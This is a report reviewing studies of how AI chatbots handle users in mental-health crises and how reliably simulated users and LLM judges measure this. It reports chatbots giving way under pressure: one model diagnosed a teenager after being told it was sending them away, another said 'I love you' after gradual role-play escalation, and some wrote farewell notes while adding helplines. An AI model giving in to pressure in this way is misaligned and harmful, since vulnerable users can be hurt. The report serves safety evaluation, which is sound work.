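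### Delusions and mania

Encouragement can be especially risky for someone in a manic episode. Suppose a woman writes that she has barely slept for three nights, has never thought more clearly and is about to spend her savings on a new business. Praising her confidence would suit many people starting a company, but it could make her mania worse. Weilnhammer and colleagues found the most concerning replies in conversations with users who had psychosis or mania. Depression and insecure attachment came next, and obsessive-compulsive disorder came last.

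The safety of the replies also depended on what the user wanted. Simulated users with OCD generally received safer replies, but not when they sought to depend on the chatbot or asked for help with a risky action. Users without a mental health condition received much less concerning replies, even when they had the same aims. A developer who tests only how a chatbot responds to flattery, or only how it responds to psychosis, could miss failures that arise when they occur together.

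Average scores differed greatly between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at 1.02 out of 10, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02, and Grok 4 had the highest. Because Claude models had also played the users and judged the replies, the researchers repeated the test of Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles. Sonnet 4.5's score rose to 1.9 but was still the lowest. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, but Grok was an exception.

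All nine models date from 2024 or 2025, so they belong to an earlier generation than most models now in use. One of the study's lead researchers works for Microsoft AI, and another is a paid consultant to it. Microsoft makes the Copilot chatbot, which was not tested.

Transluce's more recent evaluation also found that progress varies by model. Depending on the model, chatbots reinforced delusions or mania in anywhere from one conversation in 50 to more than one in three. Some newer chatbots are therefore still not safe for people with psychosis.

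Neither evaluation can show whether a reply would strengthen a real person's delusion. Morrin and colleagues point out that two people can write similar words while one is calm and open to doubt and the other is agitated and certain. Researchers would have to ask people how sure they felt of their beliefs before and after a conversation, and find out what they did next.

### Eating disorders

A request that could lead to harm for someone with an eating disorder often looks like an ordinary request for health advice. A user may ask for a stricter diet, a harder exercise routine or praise for their discipline. Tessa's failures showed how advice that is safe for most people can harm someone at risk, and language models add to this risk because they tend to help with whatever goal the user states.

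In May 2026 mpathic (2026) released a benchmark that tested whether models noticed, correctly interpreted and responded well to signs of disordered eating, including signs presented as dieting, fitness or improving one's health. Axios reports that all six models did worse than on the suicide benchmark and missed subtle but critical clues. Schlosser gave the example of someone who asks for help planning an extremely restrictive diet. An agreeable model may write the plan without asking why the person wants it.

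There is little independent evidence to compare this with. Transluce has not yet tested eating disorders, though it may adapt its method to them. The Nature Medicine audit covers five conditions, none of which is an eating disorder. *DistressBench* includes only 21 conversations about them. Even if a model handled all 21 perfectly, it could still fail in as many as about one in seven similar conversations, by the rule of three.

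The company's commercial interest therefore matters more here than it does for suicide, where others have tested the same models in more depth. The finding is plausible, but researchers who don't sell advice to AI companies need to check it, preferably with current models.

### Adolescents

In SAFE-Teen, Mock and colleagues ran every scenario twice, once without special instructions and once with a prompt for talking to teenagers, which gave the user's age range and asked the chatbot to put safety first, encourage human support and avoid romantic role-play. With the prompt, the overall failure rate fell from 43.3% to 24.9%, and every chatbot failed less often. But the prompt helped with some problems much more than others.

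| Type of failure | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging or not reducing emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Crossing a romantic or sexual boundary | 26% | 5% |
| Assisting dangerous substance use | 56% | 22% |
| Missing indirect suicide risk | 52% | 52% |
| Responding poorly to self-harm | about 75% | about 75% |

Developers can instruct a chatbot not to act like a girlfriend, but it is harder to write an instruction that makes it recognise every hint of suicide. Many of the improved replies were also only partly adequate. For emotional dependence, the share of such replies rose from 42% to 67%.

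Without the prompt, GPT-6.1 Sol had the lowest failure rate, at 14.0%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.4%. With the prompt, the rates ranged from 7.5% for Muse Spark 1.3 on its highest reasoning setting to 43.6% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. The prompt only approximates the instructions companies use for teenagers, because most companies don't publish them. A company would also need to know which users are teenagers to apply such a prompt.

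Chatbots often set a limit and then abandoned it when the teenager argued. Without the prompt, failure rates were higher when the teenager pushed back than when the teenager accepted the limit, by 11.9 percentage points for substance misuse and 11.8 points for mental health diagnosis. In one conversation, a 16-year-old with nightmares about an abusive aunt asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 whether they had post-traumatic stress disorder. It first said it couldn't diagnose them, but after the teenager complained that it was sending them away, it eventually said they probably had the disorder or something close to it.

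When a teenager declined a suggestion to talk to someone else, failures involving emotional dependence rose by 17.6 points without the prompt and by 1.6 points with it. The prompt therefore helped most when a teenager might otherwise have relied on the chatbot alone.

Self-harm without suicidal intent may need particular attention. It had the lowest average score of the 23 subjects in *DistressBench*, at 62.8%, and SAFE-Teen's failure rate for self-harm was also high. A chatbot that looks mainly for suicidal intent may not check for a recent injury once a user denies that intent.

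Companion chatbots did much worse than general-purpose ones in an October 2025 study in which researchers posed as teenagers in crisis. General-purpose chatbots replied appropriately 83.3% of the time and companion chatbots 22.2%, according to HealthDay's *Companion chatbots have fewer safeguards for teens than general assistant chatbots*. General-purpose chatbots gave specific sources of help in 73.3% of cases and companion chatbots in 11.1%. The researchers did not compare the replies with those of clinicians, according to Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks*. SAFE-Teen tested newer models but did not include companion apps, so recent improvements in general-purpose models are weak evidence that companion apps, which seem to need improvement most, have also improved.

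### Fiction and practical tasks

Someone can ask for fiction about suicide without saying that it concerns them. Transluce found that recent models still comply with creative writing requests even when details suggest that the user may be writing about their own death. The models also sometimes treat preparation for death as a practical task, such as by helping write farewell notes to loved ones. Models "aren't great at detecting that, and they'll still help with the task", Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, said in Axios' *Study* (2026).

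Chatbots now often put helpful and harmful content in the same reply. A chatbot may urge someone to seek support, then write the farewell note they asked for. This is an improvement on older models, which were more likely to provide only the harmful content. But a test that checks only for a helpline would pass such a reply, so developers could raise scores by adding helpline numbers without removing the harmful content.

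Refusing all fiction about suicide would be a poor solution, because novelists write about it and some people write to make sense of their feelings. While Schwettmann was working on the evaluation, a friend shared suicide fiction that Claude had been writing with them, which included a prediction of how Schwettmann might react. When a story draws on the user's real friends, the chatbot has good reason to stop and ask about the user before continuing, since answering takes a novelist a few seconds and the question gives someone in danger a chance to say so.

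It is less clear when the chatbot should refuse to continue. Transluce identified creative writing as one grey area, and researchers don't know how often it relieves distress and how often it worsens it. The effect may also differ between a poem about wanting to die and a farewell note to the user's sister.

Role-play can also gradually weaken a chatbot's limits. In one SAFE-Teen conversation without the special prompt, a 14-year-old who had talked to a chatbot every night for ten months asked GPT-5.6 Luna to say it loved them. It refused several times, then agreed to pretend, and eventually wrote "I love you" without the pretence. The teenager had built on the role-play by asking for only slightly more each time.

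### Languages other than English

*DistressBench* is entirely in English, and its criteria assume US crisis services. A reply that names 988, the US crisis line, can therefore score well even though the number would be useless to someone in Kenya. Mock and colleagues worked only with US clinicians and leave multilingual tests to future research. Weilnhammer and colleagues warn that their simulated users can't capture all the ways language, culture and education affect how people express symptoms.

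Chatbots may well do worse in languages other than English, because indirect signals depend heavily on idiom and clinical data is scarce in most languages. A model that misses many hints in English could miss even more in Khmer. But language models can apply much of what they learn in one language to another, so the difference might be small for widely spoken languages. These evaluations can't determine whether chatbots do worse in other languages, or by how much.

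Developers could start by translating the existing tests, but the users in them would still express distress the way Americans do. For each language a developer offers, clinicians who work in that language would need to write many new scenarios and decide which local services a good reply should mention.

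## How far can simulated users and automated graders be trusted?

In the largest recent safety tests, such as Transluce's and SAFE-Teen, language models played the people in distress and other language models graded the conversations. This is quick and cheap enough for a developer to run thousands of conversations on every new version of a chatbot. But the results depend on how well the simulated users imitate people and how well the graders judge the chatbot's replies.

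### How the test works

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a chatbot will ask about suicide when a user hints at it. The test starts with a profile of an invented user, Dana, who is 34, recently divorced and thinking about suicide, but will mention these thoughts only if asked. A language model plays Dana as a simulated user and opens by writing that she can't sleep. The chatbot and the model then take turns replying for perhaps 20 messages. Another language model, the LLM judge, reads the transcript and grades it against a rubric, a list of criteria such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts. A program then combines the grades from many conversations into a score.

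Every step can introduce errors. The profiles may leave out whole groups of real users. The model playing Dana may mention her suicidal thoughts in its second message, which makes a hard test easy. The conversation may end before the chatbot makes its mistake. The judge may count "Are you safe at home?" as a direct question about suicide, and the rubric may not cover whether the helpline number works in Dana's country. Averaging can hide a serious failure that affects only a few users.

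A judge's mistakes can also make an improvement look smaller than it is. Suppose a chatbot fails in 50 of 1,000 conversations, and the judge catches 80% of failures but also flags 5% of good conversations. It reports about 88 failures, of which 40 are real. If an update halves the real failures to 25, the judge reports about 69, so failures appear to have fallen by about a fifth instead of a half.

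### Do simulated users behave like real ones?

VERA-MH is an open-source test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, developed at the mental health company Spring Health. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, 2026) checked the test's simulated users and its automated judge against clinicians. The researchers wrote up ten profiles of adults who differed in their suicide risk and in how openly they would discuss it. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 3 each played all ten people in conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, which made 90 conversations. Six licensed clinicians from the company shared the rating, with three rating each conversation.

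The clinicians found the simulated users' overall presentation mostly realistic, with a median rating of 4 out of 5, but gave their way of communicating a median of 3. Some said the users repeated themselves. The clinicians' ratings of suicide risk matched the users' profiles 71.6% of the time. In 53 of the 59 mismatches, they saw less risk than the profile specified.

The simulated users were as open about suicide as their profiles specified in only 36.5% of ratings. The profiles had three levels of openness, so a model that ignored the specified level would have matched it about a third of the time. This is a serious weakness, because people who hide their thoughts are the hardest for a chatbot to help. The researchers have since changed the simulation to reduce repetition, so these results describe an earlier version.

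*PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated depressed patients with human speakers more directly. It tested seven language models with each of two patient-simulation methods designed for training counsellors.

| | Human speakers | Simulated patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average words per message | 18 | 64 to 319, depending on the simulator |
| Emotionally neutral messages | About 30–50% at any point | Almost none after the opening |
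| Progress | More than 40% still stuck on the problem after 16 messages | Rapid progress from about the third message |
| Vocabulary | Simpler, and very different from person to person | Richer, and similar across patients |

These differences would probably make a chatbot look safer than it is. Someone who writes "idk, just tired" gives it far less information than someone who explains their feelings in 200 words. And if simulated patients cheer up early regardless of the replies, as clients often do in AI-written training dialogues, a judge may credit the chatbot with a recovery it didn't cause.

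Larger models were not reliably better at simulating patients. With both methods, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was less like the human speakers than the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Hoang and colleagues suggest that larger models may write patients who are too coherent and self-aware.

Twenty mental health professionals checked the benchmark by choosing the more realistic of two simulated conversations. Their majority choice matched the benchmark's ranking 91.7% of the time. However, the comparisons included only simulators at least four places apart in that ranking, and the professionals agreed only moderately with one another.

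Better instructions can make a simulated patient more convincing. Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues (2025), in *MindEval*, had ten psychologists play patients from written profiles, then had GPT-5 play the same patients. The researchers plotted 432 of the psychologists' messages and GPT-5's versions on a map that places similar texts close together. GPT-5's messages were closest to the psychologists' when it had both a detailed life story and instructions on writing style. Without the style instructions, its messages were almost ten times as long as the psychologists'.

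Even with the full instructions, the model often turned a profile into a caricature. For example, its 60-year-old lawyer troubled by an old case sounded overly ominous. Stricter instructions made the patients too alike. The psychologists introduced most of the moments when a patient didn't immediately agree or engage. One psychologist said the simulated patient "often felt too easy to work with".

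Neither comparison used real patients. *MindEval* had psychologists play the patients, and *PSI-Bench* took its human conversations from actors and crowdworkers. The shortage of real counselling conversations therefore makes it hard both to train the chatbots and to check the tests.

*MindEval* also excludes people at immediate risk of harming themselves. In early trials, the models either behaved safely every time or refused to take part, so the researchers dropped the safety score. The benchmark can show whether a chatbot lectures or overwhelms a patient, but not how it handles a crisis.

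### How to measure agreement

Researchers check an automated grader by comparing its verdicts with those of several clinicians on the same replies. The simplest measure is the percentage of verdicts that match, but it can be misleading when failures are rare.

Suppose two graders each mark 10 of 100 replies as unsafe, but only five of these are the same. They agree on five unsafe replies and 85 safe ones, or 90% in all. If each had picked ten replies at random, they would still be expected to agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

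κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44.

If each had marked half the replies as unsafe and they had again agreed on 90%, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.80.

Kappa can also make good agreement look poor. In *DistressBench*, the test of replies about suicide and self-harm, clinicians agreed 92.8% of the time on whether a reply explained that the chatbot wasn't a clinician. Kappa was only 0.27, because hardly any replies did so, which made chance agreement very high. Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to this problem, was 0.92. Rein and colleagues therefore report both measures.

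Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha apply the same idea to three or more graders.

### How well judges match clinicians

In the VERA-MH study, the clinicians and the judges assessed whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it directly, guided the person to human help, was supportive, and respected the limits of AI. They could rate each one as best practice, imperfect but unlikely to cause harm, potentially very harmful, or not relevant.

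The clinicians agreed with one another at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77. GPT-4o, the main judge, reached 0.81 with their consensus, and three other models reached between 0.77 and 0.82. Each judge's ratings barely changed when the researchers ran it five times on the same conversations, which shows that the judges are consistent, though a consistent judge can still make the same mistake every time.

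An automated grader can have high overall agreement with clinicians and still miss dangerous cases. Clinicians agreed that 106 cases had "high potential for harm." Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the highest overall agreement, caught 82 of them, while GPT-5.2 caught 90 despite agreeing less overall. The difference between the two models may be due to chance, but both missed at least 15% of these cases.

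An automated grader can also give the most serious rating about as often as clinicians do, but for different reasons. GPT-4o gave it 21.8% of the time, and the clinicians 23.9%. But the clinicians gave it because the chatbot had diagnosed the user with a specific condition in 10% of their ratings of AI boundaries, while GPT-4o did so in only 1.1%. A developer who relied on GPT-4o's ratings would have had little warning that the chatbot was diagnosing users.

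*DistressBench* used a panel of three AI models as judges, which voted on each criterion. Three clinicians each gave 2,908 verdicts on replies to 75 of the test's 718 conversations. Rein and colleagues then tried all 455 three-model panels from a pool of 15 models and chose the one that agreed best with the clinicians: Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The panel's agreement with each clinician, measured by kappa, averaged 0.732, compared with 0.640 between two clinicians. Choosing the best of 455 panels could have inflated this result, but kappa was still 0.726 when the researchers tested panels on conversations they had not used to choose them.

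A different panel ranked the chatbots in almost the same order but graded more strictly, which lowered the median score from 71.4% to 66.6%. The test is therefore better for comparing chatbots than for measuring how good each one is.

LLM judges are also more reliable on some qualities than others. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) introduced MentalBench-100k, which contains 10,000 messages with one human and nine AI replies to each. Three human experts and four LLM judges rated the replies to 1,000 of these messages on a scale of 1 to 5. The judges ranked the chatbots much as the experts did on guidance and useful information, with a consistency of 0.85 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect, but their consistency on safety was only 0.26 to 0.69.

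One likely reason is that the experts' average safety scores for the nine chatbots all fell between 4.46 and 4.96, so small errors could easily change the order. The judges also scored empathy 0.58 to 0.82 points higher than the experts did. A developer can subtract a steady bias like this, but can't correct an unreliable ranking that way. The study used only single exchanges. Its judges were from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

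In *MindEval*, the automated judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, agreed with psychologists about as often as they agreed with each other, but the psychologists often disagreed. Four psychologists scored 60 conversations. When two chatbots had talked to the same patient, any two psychologists agreed on which chatbot did better between 53% and 76% of the time. The judge agreed with each psychologist between 56% and 77% of the time. Agreement by chance would be about 50%.

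Models used as judges may also favour their own replies. When Pombal and colleagues used GPT-5 as the judge instead of Claude, GPT-5's own ranking rose in 72% of conversations. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge, its own ranking rose in only 20%, so this bias isn't universal. *DistressBench* found no clear sign of it in its panel of judges.

### Why matching a consensus isn't enough

In both VERA-MH and *DistressBench*, the automated judge agreed with the clinicians' majority view more than the clinicians agreed with one another, but this doesn't mean it judges better than they do.

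Suppose every grader is right 90% of the time and makes mistakes independently. Two clinicians then agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of replies. The majority of three clinicians is right about 97% of the time, because it is wrong only when at least two of them make the same mistake. A judge that is as accurate as a single clinician would agree with that majority on about 88% of replies, which is higher than 82% only because the majority has fewer random errors. *DistressBench*'s panel has a further advantage, since it is itself a majority of three.

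Taking the majority view of several graders doesn't remove mistakes that most of them share. Suppose three American clinicians read a reply to a Cambodian man who describes tightness in his arms and legs. None of them knows that he may be describing anxiety, so they all approve advice to stretch. An automated judge that also approves it agrees with them perfectly, but all four are wrong. If the developer adjusts the judge to match these clinicians, its agreement score rises but the shared mistake goes uncorrected.

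The VERA-MH clinicians all worked for Spring Health, trained together on the rubric and received feedback during the study. Bentley warns that shared procedures and culture may have raised their agreement. Repeating the study with clinicians from other organizations would better test whether their consensus holds more widely.

### What it means when clinicians disagree

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that clinicians reached the same verdict on ChatGPT's replies 71–77% of the time. These figures don't correct for agreement by chance, as the statistic kappa does. If each clinician considered half the replies undesirable, kappa would be about 0.42 to 0.54. If each considered only a fifth undesirable, it would be about 0.09 to 0.28. OpenAI's automated scores of more than 90% measure how often replies fitted the company's description of good behaviour, not how many clinicians would approve of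 them.

Some disagreement comes from an unclear rubric. The *DistressBench* clinicians disagreed most about whether a reply recognised the person's distress. They had to judge, for example, whether a reply "identifies that this could be a suicide attempt". A reply that urges someone to call an ambulance acts on this possibility without stating it, and the instructions didn't specify whether that was enough. Rein and colleagues checked whether subtle distress led to more disagreement, but the clinicians agreed slightly more when the distress was subtle. The researchers blame the instructions and plan to clarify them.

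Graders agree more easily when they only have to check whether a reply contains something. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed grades from an earlier study. Agreement between graders (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.82 on whether a reply named a specific source of help and 0.64 on whether it directly recognised the risk.

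Clearer instructions can't settle every disagreement, because clinicians have different ideas of good care. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used the same rubric to rate 360 AI replies on eight aspects of safety and quality. Their reliability was only 0.09 to 0.30, below the 0.40 often considered the minimum. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, and their average scores differed by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale.

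In interviews, each psychiatrist gave a coherent explanation. One put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third focused on culture. If a reply opens with a crisis line's number, a safety-first psychiatrist might give it a 5 because the person sees the number at once, while one who worries that the person will feel dismissed and leave might give it a 1. The average of 3 would make the reply look mediocre, though neither psychiatrist thinks it is. Jafari and colleagues recommend that developers preserve such disagreements instead of averaging the scores. For example, a developer could report what share of clinicians considered a reply harmful. But three psychiatrists are too few to show how common each view is.

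Sometimes there may be no single right answer because graders don't know enough about the person. A direct question about suicide might relieve one user and drive another away. If clinicians who disagree about a response come to agree after learning more about the user, they were missing information. If they still disagree, they probably differ about what good care is.

| Study | What clinicians graded | Agreement between clinicians | Agreement with the judge |
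|---|---|---|---|
| Bentley | Five aspects of safety, with detailed definitions | 0.77 (alpha) | 0.81 with the consensus |
| Rein and colleagues | Whether replies met specific criteria | 0.640 (kappa) | 0.732 with individuals, 0.821 with the majority |
| OpenAI | Whether replies were desirable | 71–77% (uncorrected) | Not reported |
| Jafari and colleagues | Eight aspects of safety and quality | 0.09–0.30 (intraclass correlation) | Not tested |

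The measures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap in clinician agreement between VERA-MH and the psychiatrists' study is too large to ignore. VERA-MH gave its clinicians a form with 30 specific items, which settled many questions on which they might have differed. When there are signs of risk, the rubric counts failing to ask about suicidal thoughts as potentially very harmful. Two clinicians can apply that rule in the same way even if one of them would have waited a little longer before asking. High agreement therefore shows that clinicians can apply a rubric consistently, but not that the rubric is right.

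A detailed rubric can also turn a small difference into a large one. In VERA-MH, the worst fault decides the overall rating, so a single item can change the rating from "best practice" to "high potential for harm". When clinicians disagreed, it was most often between these two ratings.

### Finding the moment a conversation goes wrong

Because many failures develop gradually, developers would like to know which reply began the decline. Rein and colleagues asked their three clinicians to rate 492 individual replies as safe, ambiguous or unsafe, and to say whether they would send them. The clinicians agreed barely more often than chance would predict, with a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.03 for safety and 0.05 for sending. The same clinicians had reached 0.64 when they applied specific criteria to the final replies in these conversations. The researchers withdrew the turn-by-turn labels and made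 no claim about when the chatbots got worse.

The clinicians may have disagreed because they had no detailed criteria for these ratings. When a user hasn't yet mentioned suicide, one clinician may see a reply offering sleep advice as harmless, while another sees a missed opportunity. Clearer definitions and worked examples might reduce the disagreement, so the result doesn't rule out turn-by-turn grading. But an LLM judge that gives every reply a precise safety score may be measuring something that clinicians don't agree on.

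The ratings also suggest that a higher main score is only a weak sign that a clinician would approve of the whole reply. Clinicians judged that the replies they would send met 66.5% of the criteria on average, compared with 58.2% for those they would not send. This comparison is uncertain too, because clinicians agreed poorly on which replies they would send.

### Tests that repeat their makers' blind spots

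The designers of Tessa, the eating disorder chatbot, didn't expect anyone to give "Don't eat" as a healthy eating goal. If they had tested Tessa with simulated users based on their own expectations, those users would probably have set sensible goals and Tessa would have passed. Simulated testing is circular in this way because people who overlook a situation when they build a chatbot are likely to overlook it again when they write the simulated users' profiles.

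Using language models to simulate users and grade responses can also cause tests to miss failures. A model told to hint at suicide will choose hints that it associates with suicide, and a chatbot built on a similar model may recognise these more easily than a real person's hints. The automated grader may look for the same hints. The chatbots in SAFE-Teen missed about half of the indirect suicide risks, so simulated hints can be hard to recognise, but real ones could be harder.

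Simulated tests can uncover problems that developers didn't foresee, because they choose the situation but don't control the chatbot's reply. A failure is usually worth investigating. A pass is weaker evidence, because it covers only the situations the developers included and the mistakes the grader can detect.

One remedy is to have clinicians write the user's messages. Judd and colleagues recruited 43 therapists and trainees to play clients in conversations with an open model, OLMo-2-32b. The participants put prepared statements into their own words, each introducing another risk factor for suicide, such as hopelessness or an earlier attempt. They also graded 829 replies. As the risk factors accumulated, the model became less likely to invite the person to keep talking, which a test for dangerous advice alone would have missed.

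Clinicians have experience with real patients, but they may know less about people who never seek professional help, including the many young people who have told only a chatbot about their problems. Scripted messages also can't react to the chatbot. The users in *DistressBench*, for example, never answer an unexpected question or become angry at a bad reply, although the researchers checked a sample to make sure the messages still made sense after different chatbots' replies.

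Real conversations are the best source of situations that nobody imagined. OpenAI based its test of long conversations on real-world scenarios. This only partly removes the circularity, because a kind of crisis that the company's software fails to detect may never reach the test. Bentley proposes using real conversations to check whether VERA-MH's judge remains consistent and how realistic its simulated users are.

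Rein and colleagues keep half of *DistressBench* private so that a chatbot can't score well by memorising the test. *MindEval* publishes its materials but generates new conversations each time, so memorising old ones doesn't help. A developer could still tailor a chatbot to *MindEval*'s fixed profiles.

Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to notice what a test leaves out. VERA-MH's developers published their code and spent several months collecting comments from clinicians, AI developers and people with lived experience. *DistressBench*'s public half allows some of the same scrutiny. But both halves use the same 23 categories, so a kind of crisis missing from the public half is probably missing from the private one too.

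## How could better data be gathered without exposing the people in it?

Above all, developers lack whole conversations that continue over weeks, where they could see what someone writes after five days of silence. They also need more acute and ambiguous cases, a wider range of speakers, experts' judgements of the replies, and records of how people did afterwards. AI-written dialogues can't supply most of this, and privacy law and past breaches make clinics and helplines reluctant to share their data.

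Researchers have tried or proposed six ways around the problem.

| Route | What outsiders receive | What it mainly loses |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded sessions and donated chat logs | Real conversations without names, or findings from them | People who are unwilling or unable to take part |
| Summaries of real use | Descriptions of groups of conversations | Exact wording, the order of events and the rarest cases |
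| Rebuilt dialogues | Real counsellors' messages with AI-written clients | The clients' own words |
| Analysis inside the institution | Statistics and paraphrased examples | The chance for others to check the data |
| Training across several institutions | A trained model | Patterns that only a few people or one clinic contribute |
| Paid writing and role-play | Conversations that people invented | Situations the writers don't think of |

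### Recorded sessions and donated logs

The simplest approach is to ask for volunteers. *PsyDT* (2024), a project to teach a model one counsellor's personal style, recruited people online, and each chose a topic to discuss with a real counsellor. The counsellor then corrected the record of the session and removed sensitive details. Twelve sessions cost $2,000, so 1,000 would cost about $167,000 at that rate. But people who sign up for a recorded session can decide beforehand what to reveal, and few will sign up in the middle of a crisis.

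Donated chat logs avoid this weakness because the conversations took place before anyone thought of using them for research. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied people who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the researchers invited them to fill in a survey and upload their logs. Other logs came from the Human Line Project, a support organisation, which obtained each person's consent and removed identifying details before sharing the logs. The 19 usable logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Some users had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a chatbot within months, far more than any simulated test includes.

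A language model labelled the messages, and the researchers checked samples by hand. Conversations went on more than twice as long, on average, after a message from either side that expressed romantic interest as after other messages. Romance may keep people talking, or it may come up more often with people who would have kept talking anyway.

Users expressed suicidal thoughts in only 69 messages, about one in 5,700, even though the researchers had looked for people who had come to harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o, so the figures don't describe current models.

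The sample was also narrow. Only four of the 19 people gave their age or gender, and the researchers excluded non-English logs. They had no official diagnoses or later measurements of the users' health. To protect the donors, Moore and colleagues won't release the full logs. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), which analyses 185 reports of such experiences, also withholds what people wrote. Other researchers can request its coded data, but the organisation responsible for the data must approve this. These limits are reasonable, but they mean developers can read about the conversations but can't test a chatbot on them.

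Donation can also supply outcomes if researchers follow the same people over time. In *Mental Health Generative AI is Safe, Promotes Social Health, and Reduces Depression* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 305 adults opted in and completed mental health questionnaires while they used a therapy chatbot between May and September 2025. This shows that a developer can collect data on use and outcomes together. But the study did not randomly assign anyone to go without the chatbot, so it can't show that the chatbot caused an improvement. The group was also too small to support the title's claim of safety, because even if none of the 305 had come to serious harm, the true rate could be as high as 1%.

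### Summaries of real conversations

Companies can instead describe their users' conversations without sharing them. According to Axios, OpenAI and Anthropic scanned users' chats over a set period and sent Transluce only anonymised patterns for its evaluation of how chatbots handle mental health crises. Transluce used the patterns to make its simulated users more realistic, and published a dataset called MHUsage that describes how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health.

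Anthropic has explained in detail how it produces summaries of this kind for outside researchers. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) introduced the system, now called Anthropic Insights. A researcher writes a fixed set of questions, such as "What does the user ask for after mentioning suicidal thoughts?", and Claude answers them for each conversation in a sample. Software groups similar answers, and Claude writes a short description of each group, such as "help with writing a letter to family". The system drops any group with too few conversations or users. The researcher receives the remaining descriptions and the number of conversations in each group.

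Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes a pilot with teams at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR. Each team received summaries of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the results. They couldn't identify anyone, though they linked one description to a popular open-source software project.

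Dropping small groups from the results protects the people in them, but it also hides edge cases. Suppose a situation arises in one conversation in 10,000 and the system drops groups of fewer than 50. A sample of 250,000 conversations would contain about 25 examples, so the results would omit it. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially, which will hide more edge cases. The company could compensate by searching a larger sample. Ten million conversations would contain about 1,000 examples, enough to report without lowering the minimum.

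A larger sample wouldn't help if the system puts a conversation in the wrong group. The man who asks for care instructions for his dog before a possible suicide attempt might appear under "pet care", because each of his requests is ordinary. The system can also report problems that don't exist. Anthropic warns that Claude will name a problem in every conversation, however minor, if the question requires one. A researcher who asks what sign of crisis each user shows must therefore allow the answer "none".

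Summaries are most useful for correcting tests. If they show that real users write short, flat messages, a developer can stop testing on simulated users who explain their feelings in 200 words. But developers can't use summaries to teach a chatbot how to reply, because they leave out the conversations. Summaries also don't track individual users over time, and Anthropic says it would have to revisit its privacy analysis before supporting research that does.

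### Real counsellors, rewritten clients

In *PsyDial*, Qiu and Lan (2025) kept part of each real conversation. Their method has four steps: Retrieve, Mask, Reconstruct and Refine. According to *Words Caught in the Heart* (2026), they masked the clients' messages and had a language model reconstruct them, so that readers would see less of the original.

For example, suppose a midwife writes that she cries in the hospital car park before every shift, and the counsellor asks what happens when she goes inside. A model could replace her message with one from an office worker who cries before going into work. The counsellor's question would still make sense, and the conversation would no longer mention the midwife's job.

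This approach preserves much that fully synthetic data lacks. *PsyDial* has 2,382 Chinese conversations averaging about 76 messages each, compared with about 30 in ESConv's chats between crowdworkers. The counsellors' words come from real sessions, so a model can learn when a professional asks a question and when they wait.

But counsellors repeat what clients tell them, so if the midwife's counsellor asks who looks after the twins, someone has to edit that message too. The service also still holds the original conversations, so the method protects clients from readers of the published dataset but not from a breach at the service.

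Rewriting can also hide a counsellor's mistakes. Suppose a client writes "I just want to sleep", meaning he wants to die, and the counsellor misses this and suggests going to bed earlier. A model that sees only the suggestion would probably invent a client with insomnia. The published dialogue would then show a sensible answer about sleep instead of a missed warning. Developers who want to study ambiguous messages therefore need the client's original words, or at least a clinician's note of what the client meant.

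### Keeping the analysis inside the institution

Researchers can analyse conversations where they are stored and take away only the results. *EMPATH* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,478 conversations from the US charity Crisis Text Line. The texters had identified themselves as Black or African American in an optional survey afterwards, and the volunteers had tagged the conversations as about grief.

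Crisis Text Line removed identifying details from the conversations before sharing them with researchers, who signed an agreement on how they could use the data. The researchers ran a small Llama model on their own secure computers and sent nothing to an outside AI company. Social work researchers labelled the emotions in 100 of the conversations so the team could compare the model's output with human judgments. The published excerpts are paraphrased.

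The results help fill a gap that ESConv leaves, because these were real crisis conversations with trained volunteers. About 91% began with the texter in a negative mood and 71% ended in a positive one. The conversations followed five routes, from early relief to distress that stayed high, with 19–22% on each. When two language models wrote similar conversations by taking turns, 64% followed the route of unresolved distress, partly because of how the software ended them.

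On average, distress rose slightly after volunteers asked questions. The researchers think this is because a question prompts someone to say more.

Running everything locally limited the choice of models, and the small model made mistakes. It labelled one message "hopeful" although the texter had written, in the researchers' paraphrase, that they felt alone and that almost the only person who understood was their son. The message used features of African American Language, a variety of English. Such language was uncommon in the collection, so these errors probably had little effect on the averages, but they make the results least reliable for speakers whom other datasets also tend to miss.

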